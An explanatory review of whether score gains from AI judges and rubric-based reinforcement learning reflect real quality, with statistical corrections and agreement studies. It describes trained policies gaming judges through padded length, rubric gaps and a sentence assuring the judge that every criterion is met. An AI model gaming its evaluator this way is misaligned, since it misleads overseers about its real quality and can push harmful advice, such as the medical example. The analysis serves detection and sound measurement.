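# Do Gains Measured by AI Judges Reflect Real Improvements in Quality?

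## How a judge's score becomes a reward, and why a rise in it needs checking

An AI judge is a language model, or a trained reward model, that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two. Developers rely on judges for tasks that have no answer key. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known one or run code against tests, but it can't check medical advice, essays or research plans this way. Two good essays on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, so comparing an essay with a reference essay is a poor way to judge its quality.

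*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ideal test of a research plan is to carry it out. But that is slow and expensive, and in medicine a flawed plan also raises ethical problems. Human experts can grade such work on paper, but not in the quantities that training requires. A medical training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) generated eight answers to each of 64 prompts and repeated this 300 times, producing 153,600 answers, each with a checklist of roughly 30 items.

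A judge can grade that many answers at a price developers will pay, and it doesn't need to be a very capable model. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the untrained model as the grader. They argued that checking a plan against a list is easier than writing one, and that imperfect grades are good enough if they tend to favor better plans. Much of the dispute about judge-scored gains is over whether grades still favor better answers after a model has been trained heavily to raise them.

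Judges do two jobs. One is to score benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models. Four of these matter most here:

- AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, puts 805 fixed instructions to a model and to a baseline model, and a judge's preferences between the paired answers give the model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.
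- Arena-Hard, from Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, follows a similar plan with 500 more demanding prompts, and its judge sees each pair of answers in both orders.
- Chatbot Arena uses people instead of a judge: visitors type a request, read answers from two models whose names they cannot see, and vote for the better one.
- HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written checklists, which a judge applies to each answer. Its scores are sensitive to the length of an answer, so some developers, as in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), now print a length-adjusted score beside the plain one.

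The judge also supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that score well.

### One training step

The model in training is the policy, and the base model is the same policy as it stood before the training began. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria against which the judge checks an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a recipe that much later work has followed or modified. One step of it runs like this:

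1. The policy receives a prompt, for example a patient's question, and writes 16 different answers to it.
2. The training judge, the judge whose scores serve as the reward, reads each answer and marks every criterion of the rubric as met or unmet. Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model.
3. A formula turns the marks into one number, the reward.
4. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt. It then adjusts the policy so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average answers less so.

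The formula in step 3 is a normalised weighted sum:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The term $c_j$ equals 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1. Gunjal and colleagues gave a criterion a weight of 1.0 if it was essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. Criteria about common mistakes had a weight of 0.9 and were worded so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the judge gives after reading the whole rubric, and this did somewhat better overall. The weighted sum is still more common, and its effects are easier to trace.

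Step 4 usually runs on an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces it to the DeepSeekMath paper and stresses that an answer's value is entirely relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future.

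### Two answers to one question

In one training prompt from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and wants to know the cause. The full rubric has 32 criteria. A simplified rubric with four invented criteria, based on the same clinical requirements and using the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, is enough to show how the weighted sum works.

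The short answer reads: "Pain like this after a crash can mean a serious internal injury. Go to an emergency department now."

The long answer reads: "After a collision, neck pain often comes from whiplash, which is a strain of the neck muscles. A doctor would examine you, order blood tests and perhaps arrange a CT scan, a detailed kind of X-ray. If the pain lasts longer than a week, book an appointment. In summary, injuries of this kind are usually minor and heal with rest."

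| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to seek urgent care in person | 1.0 | met | unmet |
| Names whiplash or neck strain as a common injury | 0.7 | unmet | met |
| Describes the examination, tests and imaging | 0.7 | unmet | met |
| Explains technical terms and ends with a summary | 0.3 | unmet | met |
| Reward | 2.7 in total | 1.0 / 2.7 = 0.37 | 1.7 / 2.7 = 0.63 |

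The long answer scores higher, although it tells someone who may be badly injured to wait a week. Every mark in the table is correct, but three easier criteria together outweigh the one that matters. If these two answers were the whole group, the mean reward would be 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.13. The long answer would get an advantage of +1 and the short one −1, so the update would make the policy more likely to give the dangerous answer.

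Real rubrics create the same incentive. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

After training against such a reward, the policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters. A separate judge failed this answer on both of the physician-written criteria for the case, one of which requires that verbose text not obscure an emergency referral. However, the case was hand-picked, and the answer was graded by a model rather than a doctor. The editing test is better evidence because it covers 300 cases and measures the incentive before any training.

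### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$S(y)=Q(y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

$Q$ is the true quality of the answer, which nobody observes directly. $B$ is bias, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the random scatter in the judge's scores. Wang and colleagues use $B$ for a judge's own tendencies, such as favoring long or flattering answers. $B$ can also include every other systematic difference between score and quality, such as those caused by faults in the rubric, and this broader definition is more useful for checking whether a gain is real.

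Noise is the least of the problems, because it averages out. If the scatter on a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.2, then over 1,000 independent prompts the scatter in the average is about 0.006. Bias does not shrink with more prompts. Write $S_0$, $Q_0$ and $B_0$ for the base model's averages and $S_1$, $Q_1$ and $B_1$ for those of the trained policy. Once the noise has averaged out,

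$$S_1-S_0=(Q_1-Q_0)+(B_1-B_0)$$

The left side is the judge-rewarded gain, the rise in judge score from the base model to the trained policy. Suppose the judge scores every answer 0.10 too high. Then $B_1$ equals $B_0$, the last bracket is zero, and the judge-rewarded gain equals the gain in quality. This constant error doesn't affect training either, because it raises each reward and the group's mean by 0.10, leaving every advantage unchanged.

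Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rely on this cancellation in *Rubric Dropout*, where they plot two judges' scores during training. A fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down, so it cannot make one judge's curve fall while the other's rises. They therefore read such a divergence as a sign that the policy is exploiting the training judge. They concede that the argument fails if the second judge's errors change along with the policy.

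$B$ can easily change even if the judge doesn't, because it depends on the answers and training changes them. Suppose a judge adds 0.01 for every hundred words. The base model writes 300 words and gets 0.03 extra, while the trained policy writes 1,200 words and gets 0.12. If quality stays at 0.40, the average score still rises from 0.43 to 0.52, and none of that gain is real. The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lengthened answers by roughly this factor of four. GRPO also tends to train the policy to exploit this kind of bias, because in any group of equally good answers the longer ones have the positive advantages.

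Reward hacking means raising the reward in ways that do not raise the quality it should measure. The exact definition varies. Wang and colleagues require that bias grow while quality stays flat or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues, requires that the true objective get worse. Neither definition covers a run in which quality rises by 0.05 and bias by 0.10. The model in that run has improved, but two thirds of its reported gain comes from bias, and readers cannot tell this from the benchmark table.

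### Judge error and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of false gain. In the first, which the paper calls verifier failure, the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet. In the second, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

In the car-accident example, a careless judge might read the advice to book an appointment after a week and mark the urgent-care criterion as met, which would raise the long answer's reward from 0.63 to 1.00. Mahmoud and colleagues found mistakes of this type when they sorted wrongly credited criteria. Some judges accepted text on the right topic in place of the precise claim. Others passed a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, or treated something the answer merely implied as stated.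 *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which experimenters deleted the passage that should have earned the credit and judges sometimes still gave the credit. Cancelling credit for absent content could reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, so an error on one criterion can decide whether training encourages or discourages that answer.

With a perfect judge, the long answer's score drops to 0.63, which is still higher than the short one's. No criterion takes points off for telling the patient that the injury is probably minor. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics often have gaps like this because it is much easier to list the facts and warnings an answer should contain than all the ways it can mislead, ramble or overstate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points, which lets minor ones make up for a missing vital one. It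 reports that regrouping the same criteria, without rewording them, undid part of the damage. Both explanations can be true, and they can be treated together when checking a gain because a more accurate judge would fix neither problem.

The two sources add up. Let $R^*$ be the reward that an errorless judge would give under the same rubric. Leaving noise aside,

$$B=(S-R^*)+(R^*-Q)$$

The first bracket is judge error and the second is rubric error. If the long answer's true quality is 0.20, the careless judge's score of 1.00 is 0.80 too high, with 0.37 due to the judge and 0.43 due to the rubric. Both errors can contribute to the same symptom. Goel and colleagues say their plans grew longer during early training runs because a longer plan is more likely to touch more rubric items and because judges favour length anyway.

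Gunjal and colleagues' best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a policy rewarded with a plain rating from 1 to 10. The source of this gain is uncertain because gpt-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmark. HealthBench uses rubrics written by physicians, while training used machine-written ones, which gives some protection against a gain that exists only under the training rubric. But this difference gives no protection against gpt-4o-mini's errors. The same study found a 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, so at least some of what the method taught carried over to a test where a judge's preferences have little influence.

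To tell real gains from false ones, experimenters need to check them against something other than the training judge and its rubric. One option is a reference judge, which they keep out of training and use only to check the result. It is usually a stronger model, but its scores are not ground truth.

| Kind of check | What it compares | Can it detect judge error? | Can it detect an incomplete rubric? |
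|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from a human-labelled sample | Judge scores with human labels on some of the same answers | Yes | Yes, if people rate overall quality |
| Agreement study | Judge verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers | Yes, for answers like those in the study | Only if people judge without the rubric |
| Rescoring by a reference judge | The training judge's marks with the reference judge's, under one rubric | Yes, except errors both judges share | No |
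| Rubric-free judging or held-out criteria | Base and trained answers, judged overall or on criteria absent from training | Not separately | Yes |
| Style control | Preferences before and after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting | Only the part due to length or formatting | Only the part due to length or formatting |
| Blinded human evaluation | Human ratings of base and trained answers, with the model's identity and the judge's score hidden | Yes, but not separately | Yes, but not separately |

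## Theory: how judge errors create a false gain, and how human labels correct it

The easiest case to work through is a judge that simply passes or fails each answer. Let $q$ be the share of answers that are truly good, as careful human raters would label them. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of good answers that it passes, and its false-positive rate $f$ is the share of bad answers that it passes. (Many papers report specificity instead, which is $1-f$.) The answers that pass are the good ones the judge recognises plus the bad ones it wrongly credits, so the observed pass rate is

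$$p=qs+(1-q)f$$

Suppose 40% of the base model's answers are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. Training then raises the false-positive rate to 0.35 by making bad answers look better to the judge, and changes nothing else.

| Out of 100 answers | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good, passed | 38 | 38 |
| Good, failed | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, passed | 6 | 21 |
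| Bad, failed | 54 | 39 |
| Judge score | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The judge-rewarded gain is 15 points, and the trained policy gives no more good answers than before.

Another way to write the formula is $p=f+(s-f)q$. If $s$ and $f$ stay fixed, a change in $q$ moves $p$ by $(s-f)$ times as much. With the base model's rates that factor is 0.85, so a real gain of 10 points appears as 8.5. A judge with fixed error rates therefore understates real gains, but it cannot reverse them as long as it passes good answers more often than bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a judge also pulls models' scores towards each other: with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3, it overrates every model whose true score is below 75% and underrates every model above that. A judge can show a gain where there is none only if its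 error rates change.

### Why training changes the error rates

Goodhart's law is that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Here the relationship is between the judge's score (the measure) and the quality of the answers (the goal). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

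The regressional effect is the mildest. When a developer selects answers by their score, the selection includes bad answers that the judge passed by mistake. If the developer keeps only the 44 of the base model's 100 answers that pass, the judge score rises from 44% to 100%, while the true share of good answers rises from 40% to 86% (38 of 44), so 46 of the 56 points gained are real. The judge hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate on the remaining answers is 100%, because the bad answers it failed are gone. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. But it can't explain the table above, where quality didn't improve at all, because selecting among existing answers with a judge that favors good ones always raises their average quality.

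That holds for pass-fail verdicts, but with graded scores, much depends on how large the judge's rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure that equals the goal plus a random error. Normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the top-scoring items are mostly those with the largest errors, and among them a higher score goes with lower quality. Judge scores have a maximum, so the result doesn't apply exactly, but a judge that sometimes gives full marks to nonsense is closer to the power-law case than to the normal one.

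In the extremal case, training produces answers unlike any on which people had checked the judge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional case to interpolation and the extremal case to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal case is harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply. If the rates of 0.95 and 0.10 were measured on answers of 300 words, they give little assurance about answers of 1,200 words. The judge may have learned a rule that works only within the familiar range, such as that more detail is better, or it may be unable to check long answers at all.

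Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model may learn to favor length itself because informative answers tend to be long.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this kind of correlation also affects how soon a policy learns to exploit a shortcut. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer showed one chosen feature, and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the adjusted score. Early in training, they used an odds ratio to measure whether the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, where 1 means no association. On an instruction-following dataset, the use of certain words had a ratio of 1.09, and the policy began to exploit the bonus at about step 116. Self-praise had a ratio of 0.53, and the policy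 began to exploit it at about step 478. Within each of the two datasets, features with lower ratios took longer to be exploited. This pattern comes from only six runs, and in two others the policy never learned to exploit the bonus.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding the snakes. Training against a judge creates a comparable incentive because it reinforces whatever earns the reward, including a sentence that assures the judge that the answer meets every criterion. The false-positive rate rises whether or not the policy counts as an agent, so the distinction is less important for measurement, but it may matter for forecasting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered its own models too weak to manipulate a judge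 deliberately and cautioned that its results might not hold for models that could.

A developer can use error rates measured before training to estimate the size of the regressional effect, but not the extremal, causal or adversarial effects, which depend on answers that the base model rarely or never wrote.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Selection can also turn harmless noise into bias, if a developer computes several noisy averages and reports the highest.

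In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a small training run that illustrates the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instruction-following prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the training judge, and set aside 81 of the 402 prompts for validation. Every five steps, for 50 steps, they scored a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on those 81 prompts. They reported the best of the ten checkpoints, from step 25, which had a mean rubric score of 0.795, against 0.756 for the base model. A standard paired test gives p = 0.032 for this difference. That would normally count as significant, but the test assumes that the checkpoint was chosen without using the same 81 prompts.

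A rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute to the reported gain of 0.039. The reported effect size implies a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. If all ten checkpoints were exactly as good as the base model and their errors were independent, the best of them would still score about 0.026 above the base model on average, two thirds of the reported gain. About 15% of the time, it would look at least as convincing as step 25 did. Luck probably contributed less than this, because the checkpoints share the same prompts and base scores, so their errors are correlated.

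Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this and call the p-value descriptive. As a further check, they generated new answers from both models and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain fell to 0.023 (p = 0.243). Since both the answers and the judge changed, the drop could come from losing the lucky answers that helped the checkpoint get selected, from a policy fitted to Gemini's errors, or from chance alone. The interval around 0.023 includes both zero and the original gain of 0.039. Padding seems unlikely to explain the original gain, because the policy's answers became a third shorter. A test set left unused until the checkpoint was chosen would have removed the selection bias, but not any errors by the judge.

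### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If an evaluator knows $s$ and $f$, the formula for the pass rate can run backwards:

$$q=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues propose it for AI judges. The denominator is Youden's $J$, a standard measure of a test's quality. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often.

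To estimate the two rates, people label a calibration sample of answers that the judge also scores. It matters a great deal whose answers these are. A developer who labels only the base model's answers will find rates of 0.95 and 0.10 and may use them for both models:

$$\text{base: }\frac{0.44-0.10}{0.85}=0.40\qquad\text{trained: }\frac{0.59-0.10}{0.85}=0.58$$

The correction produces a false gain of about 18 points, more than the 15 points in the raw scores, because it leaves the new errors in place and then divides them by 0.85. With the trained policy's own false-positive rate, the second calculation becomes $(0.59-0.35)/(0.95-0.35)=0.40$, and the gain disappears.

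Lee and colleagues argue that the correction remains valid under distribution shift, when the test answers differ from the calibration sample. They prove this for one kind of shift, a change in the share of good answers. If training raised $q$ to 0.60 without changing the judge's error rates, the judge would pass 61% of answers, and correcting this figure with the error rates measured on the base model would give the true value of 0.60. The proof assumes that the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers are the same in both samples. Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. This seems reasonable when the same model answers new questions, but much less so when a policy has been trained against that judge, because training rewards the bad answers that the judge passes. They also discuss a weaker assumption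 that allows for features such as length and style, but an evaluator would have to know which features matter.

Using the same judge error rates for both models can mislead even when neither model was trained against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. By the answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The judge, Mistral Large, graded both models poorly but was much worse on Gemma's answers ($J$ = 0.09) than on Qwen's ($J$ = 0.38). Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). Separate rates for each model gave an estimate near zero, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better.

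Biology was a bad case, and its low $J$ was a warning sign. The judge was better on the mathematics questions. Its error rates on the two models did not clearly differ, and the models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. In Fiedler's simulations, when $J$ was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than leaving the scores uncorrected.

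### Prediction-powered inference

A different method skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average error directly. In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large number $N$ of answers, and people label a further $n$ answers that the judge also scores. With $z$ for the judge's score and $h$ for the human label, the estimate is

$$\hat q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-z_j)$$

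Suppose the judge passes 590 of 1,000 answers from the trained policy, and people label another 100. If this sample matches the proportions in the table of 100 answers above, the judge passes 21 bad answers and fails 2 good ones. The human label minus the judge's label is −1 for each of the 21, +1 for each of the 2, and 0 for the rest. The mean difference over the 100 answers is −0.19, so the corrected estimate is 0.59 − 0.19 = 0.40. For the base model, the same procedure gives 0.44 − 0.04 = 0.40.

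The method also works with graded scores, which suits rubric rewards between 0 and 1, provided that people score on the same scale. The cause of the judge's error doesn't matter either. Length, flattery and a gap in the rubric all appear in the same difference, as long as people judge overall quality and don't fall for the same tricks. As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, the labels have to come from each model's own answers:

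| Estimate | Base model | Trained policy | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0.44 | 0.59 | 15 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, base model's error rates for both | 0.40 | 0.58 | 18 points |
| Prediction-powered, base model's labels for both | 0.40 | 0.55 | 15 points |
| Either method, each model's own labels | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

These are averages over many possible samples, and a single sample of 100 labels will be off by some amount. The variance of the estimate has two parts:

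$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat q)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(z)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h-z)}{n}$$

More judge scores shrink the first part, but only more human labels shrink the second. The 95% interval is about ±6 points for the base model and about ±9 for the trained policy. The latter is only slightly better than the interval of just under ±10 from using the 100 human labels alone. The rise in false positives that inflates the score also makes the judge less useful for reducing the number of human labels needed. For the difference between the two models, the interval is about ±11 points if their answers come from separate prompts. A hundred labels per model are therefore enough to cast serious doubt on a 15-point gain, but too few to distinguish a small real gain from no gain.

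A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for pass-fail scores no other unbiased method does better with the same data. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true value of 4.8. Its interval, from 6 to 24 points, just missed the true value.

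### Intervals that include the judge's errors

An ordinary confidence interval around a judge score is calculated as if every verdict were correct. For the trained policy's 1,000 answers, it would be 0.59 ± 0.03, which excludes the true value of 0.40. Scoring more answers would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

Lee and colleagues derive an interval that also reflects the uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except by chance at a few settings, while theirs contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and six older models, their intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But these intervals were 18 to 27 points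 wide, too wide to separate models that differ by a few points.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction. A model classified 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not, and the study estimated the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) from 164 labelled pairs. To obtain intervals, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, redrawing the papers and the error rates each time. The correction assumes the same error rates for all pairs, which the study lists as a limitation.

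Other recent methods relax this assumption only in part. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and can let them differ between groups of answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) combines automatic scoring with human audits of some items, but it assumes that the scoring model behaves stably, and its tests cover multiple-choice benchmarks rather than open-ended answers. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) constructs intervals meant to contain the human score of a single answer about 90% of the time. These can help decide which answers a person should review, but they are not intervals for a model's average score or for a gain.

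Fiedler recommends that every report state whether its scores are corrected and whether the models share a calibration sample, and that it give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ with intervals. A report comparing two models should also give the difference in $J$ between them. In the worked example, $J$ falls from 0.85 to 0.60 during training, and readers would see the drop if the developer reported both values. But the mathematics questions showed that similar values of $J$ don't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. When the diagnostics look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the estimator with the most favorable result.

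### How many labels a judge can save

Labelling each new policy's answers is expensive, so it is worth asking how much of this work the judge can replace. Dorner and colleagues show that the answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between human labels and judge verdicts. Even with unlimited judge scores, $n$ labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. In the worked example $\rho^2$ is 0.70 for the base model and 0.36 for the trained policy. A hundred labels are thus worth at most about 340 on the base model's answers and about 155 on the trained policy's.

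Their main result, which concerns strong models, assumes that the judge agrees with the human labels on at least half of the answers, but that this agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's answers that are good. Then $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the judge can at best double the value of the labels. An example makes this plausible. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are good and the judge is right about 90, so there are 10 bad answers and the judge makes 10 mistakes. Each bad answer it passes is one of those mistakes, and the rest are good answers it rejects. It therefore rejects as many good answers as bad ones, so half of its rejections are wrong.

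The theorem assumes pass-fail human labels, random sampling and an unbiased estimator that doesn't model individual prompts. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to graded judge scores, but only for prediction-powered inference. They also tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers. With pass-fail verdicts, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Newer judges are not exempt from the limit just because they are better, since it depends on how the judge compares with the model under evaluation, and those models have improved too.

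The assumption most open to challenge is that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. Goel and colleagues chose their grader on the premise that checking a research plan is easier than writing one, and Dorner and colleagues accept that their bound does not cover such tasks. If the judge makes only a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. The bound does not cover the worked example either, because the judge grades 92% of the base model's answers correctly, while only 40% of the model's answers are good. Each human-labelled sample can be used to measure whether a judge keeps this advantage after training.

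With the Rogan-Gladen correction, using a judge can give a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. Using 100 labels to estimate the judge's error rates on the trained policy's answers gives an interval of about ±13 points, compared with ±10 from counting the labels directly. Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect in real data. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven judges they tried would have beaten human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came close. On AlpacaEval, a cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-mini, did beat human labels alone.

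Dorner and colleagues also warn against using a high agreement rate as a substitute for these calculations. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of answers, its score for a model can still be 15 points too high or too low. In the worst case, the judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if they differ by more than 30 points. High agreement also doesn't show that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a "judge" that passes nine answers in ten at random agrees with the human labels 82% of the time. It gets the model's average exactly right, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are good.

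## Agreement studies between judges and people

An agreement study gives the same answers to an AI judge and to people and counts how often their verdicts match. Developers usually offer this kind of study as evidence that a judge works. The sample is often only a few hundred answers, labelled before any model is trained on the judge's scores. The result depends on the statistic used, the people chosen for comparison and, most of all, the task.

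### The statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Two raters can match often by luck, as with the judge that passes nine answers in ten at random and still agrees with people 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the random judge scores 0.

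Percent agreement and kappa can rank studies differently. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.82. In *SciIntBench* (2026), annotators labelled how models respond to requests that may breach research integrity. Pairs of annotators agreed less often, on 90.5% to 93.2% of responses, but their kappa was higher, at 0.85 to 0.89. Their kappa was higher because chance alone would produce only about 36% agreement on the integrity labels, compared with about 69% on the exam items.

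On a graded scale, plain kappa treats a near miss like a complete contradiction, while quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two annotators coded the same 100 observations and agreed on 76% of them, with a plain kappa of 0.557 and a weighted kappa of 0.806. Merging the codes into "permissive" and everything else gave a kappa of 0.677. A weighted kappa from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a plain kappa from another.

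Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Spearman correlation compares two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s places in the two lists and $n$ is the number of items, then without ties

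$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a judge ranks ten models in the same order as people do, except that it swaps two neighbours. Two models are then each one place off, so $\sum d_i^2=2$ and Spearman's $\rho=1-12/990=0.988$. If the judge instead swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list, it gets the order of all five pairs wrong, but $\rho$ is still 0.94.

Item-level agreement compares a judge with people on single answers or pairs of answers, while system-level correlation compares their rankings of whole models. AlpacaEval's close match with Chatbot Arena is a system-level correlation. Ten models from different companies and years usually differ a lot in quality, so even a crude judge can rank most of them correctly. Two checkpoints of one model are much closer in quality, and a judge with a system-level correlation of 0.988 could still rank them in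 the wrong order.

Correlation across single items misses a different problem, a constant offset between judge and human scores. If a judge rates every answer one point higher than people do, the correlation is perfect even though the two never give the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, each with three human annotations. 36 judges met the entry requirement of a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of them reached the top tier on kappa. A constant offset would cancel out when calculating a gain from the judge's scores, so a judge that fails on kappa for this reason alone could still measure gains properly.

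### Tasks with a reference or a rule

AI judges agree closely with people when they only have to compare an answer with a known one. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long data-analysis sessions. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checked whether each result matched a reference answer in meaning and numbers. In a blind audit of 450 answers, people agreed with the judge on 93.1%, with a kappa of 0.86.

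The judge made 31 errors, scoring too leniently in 22 and too strictly in 9, which made its average score in the audit 2.9 points too high. The second and third models on the benchmark are only 1.9 points apart, so their order is reliable only if the judge is about equally lenient with both.

Three other studies show how judge–human agreement compares with agreement among people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators and a judge decided whether chatbot replies violated a given rule. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), experts and judges assessed machine-written surveys of research literature. The third is the exam study. The table also includes the integrity study.

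| Study | Verdict | Judge–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SciIntBench* | Response to a research-integrity request | 0.86 and 0.87 (two judges) | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Reply breaks a given rule or not | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *DeepSurvey* | Quality of a literature survey | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Exam answer meets a criterion or not | 0.64 and 0.69 (two reviewers) | 0.82 |

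Some of the small gaps in the table are weak evidence that AI judges match people. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the human agreement rate of 88.9% comes from 90 comparisons, so its margin of error is roughly ±6 points. The judge, at 86.7%, could be as good as a person or several points worse.

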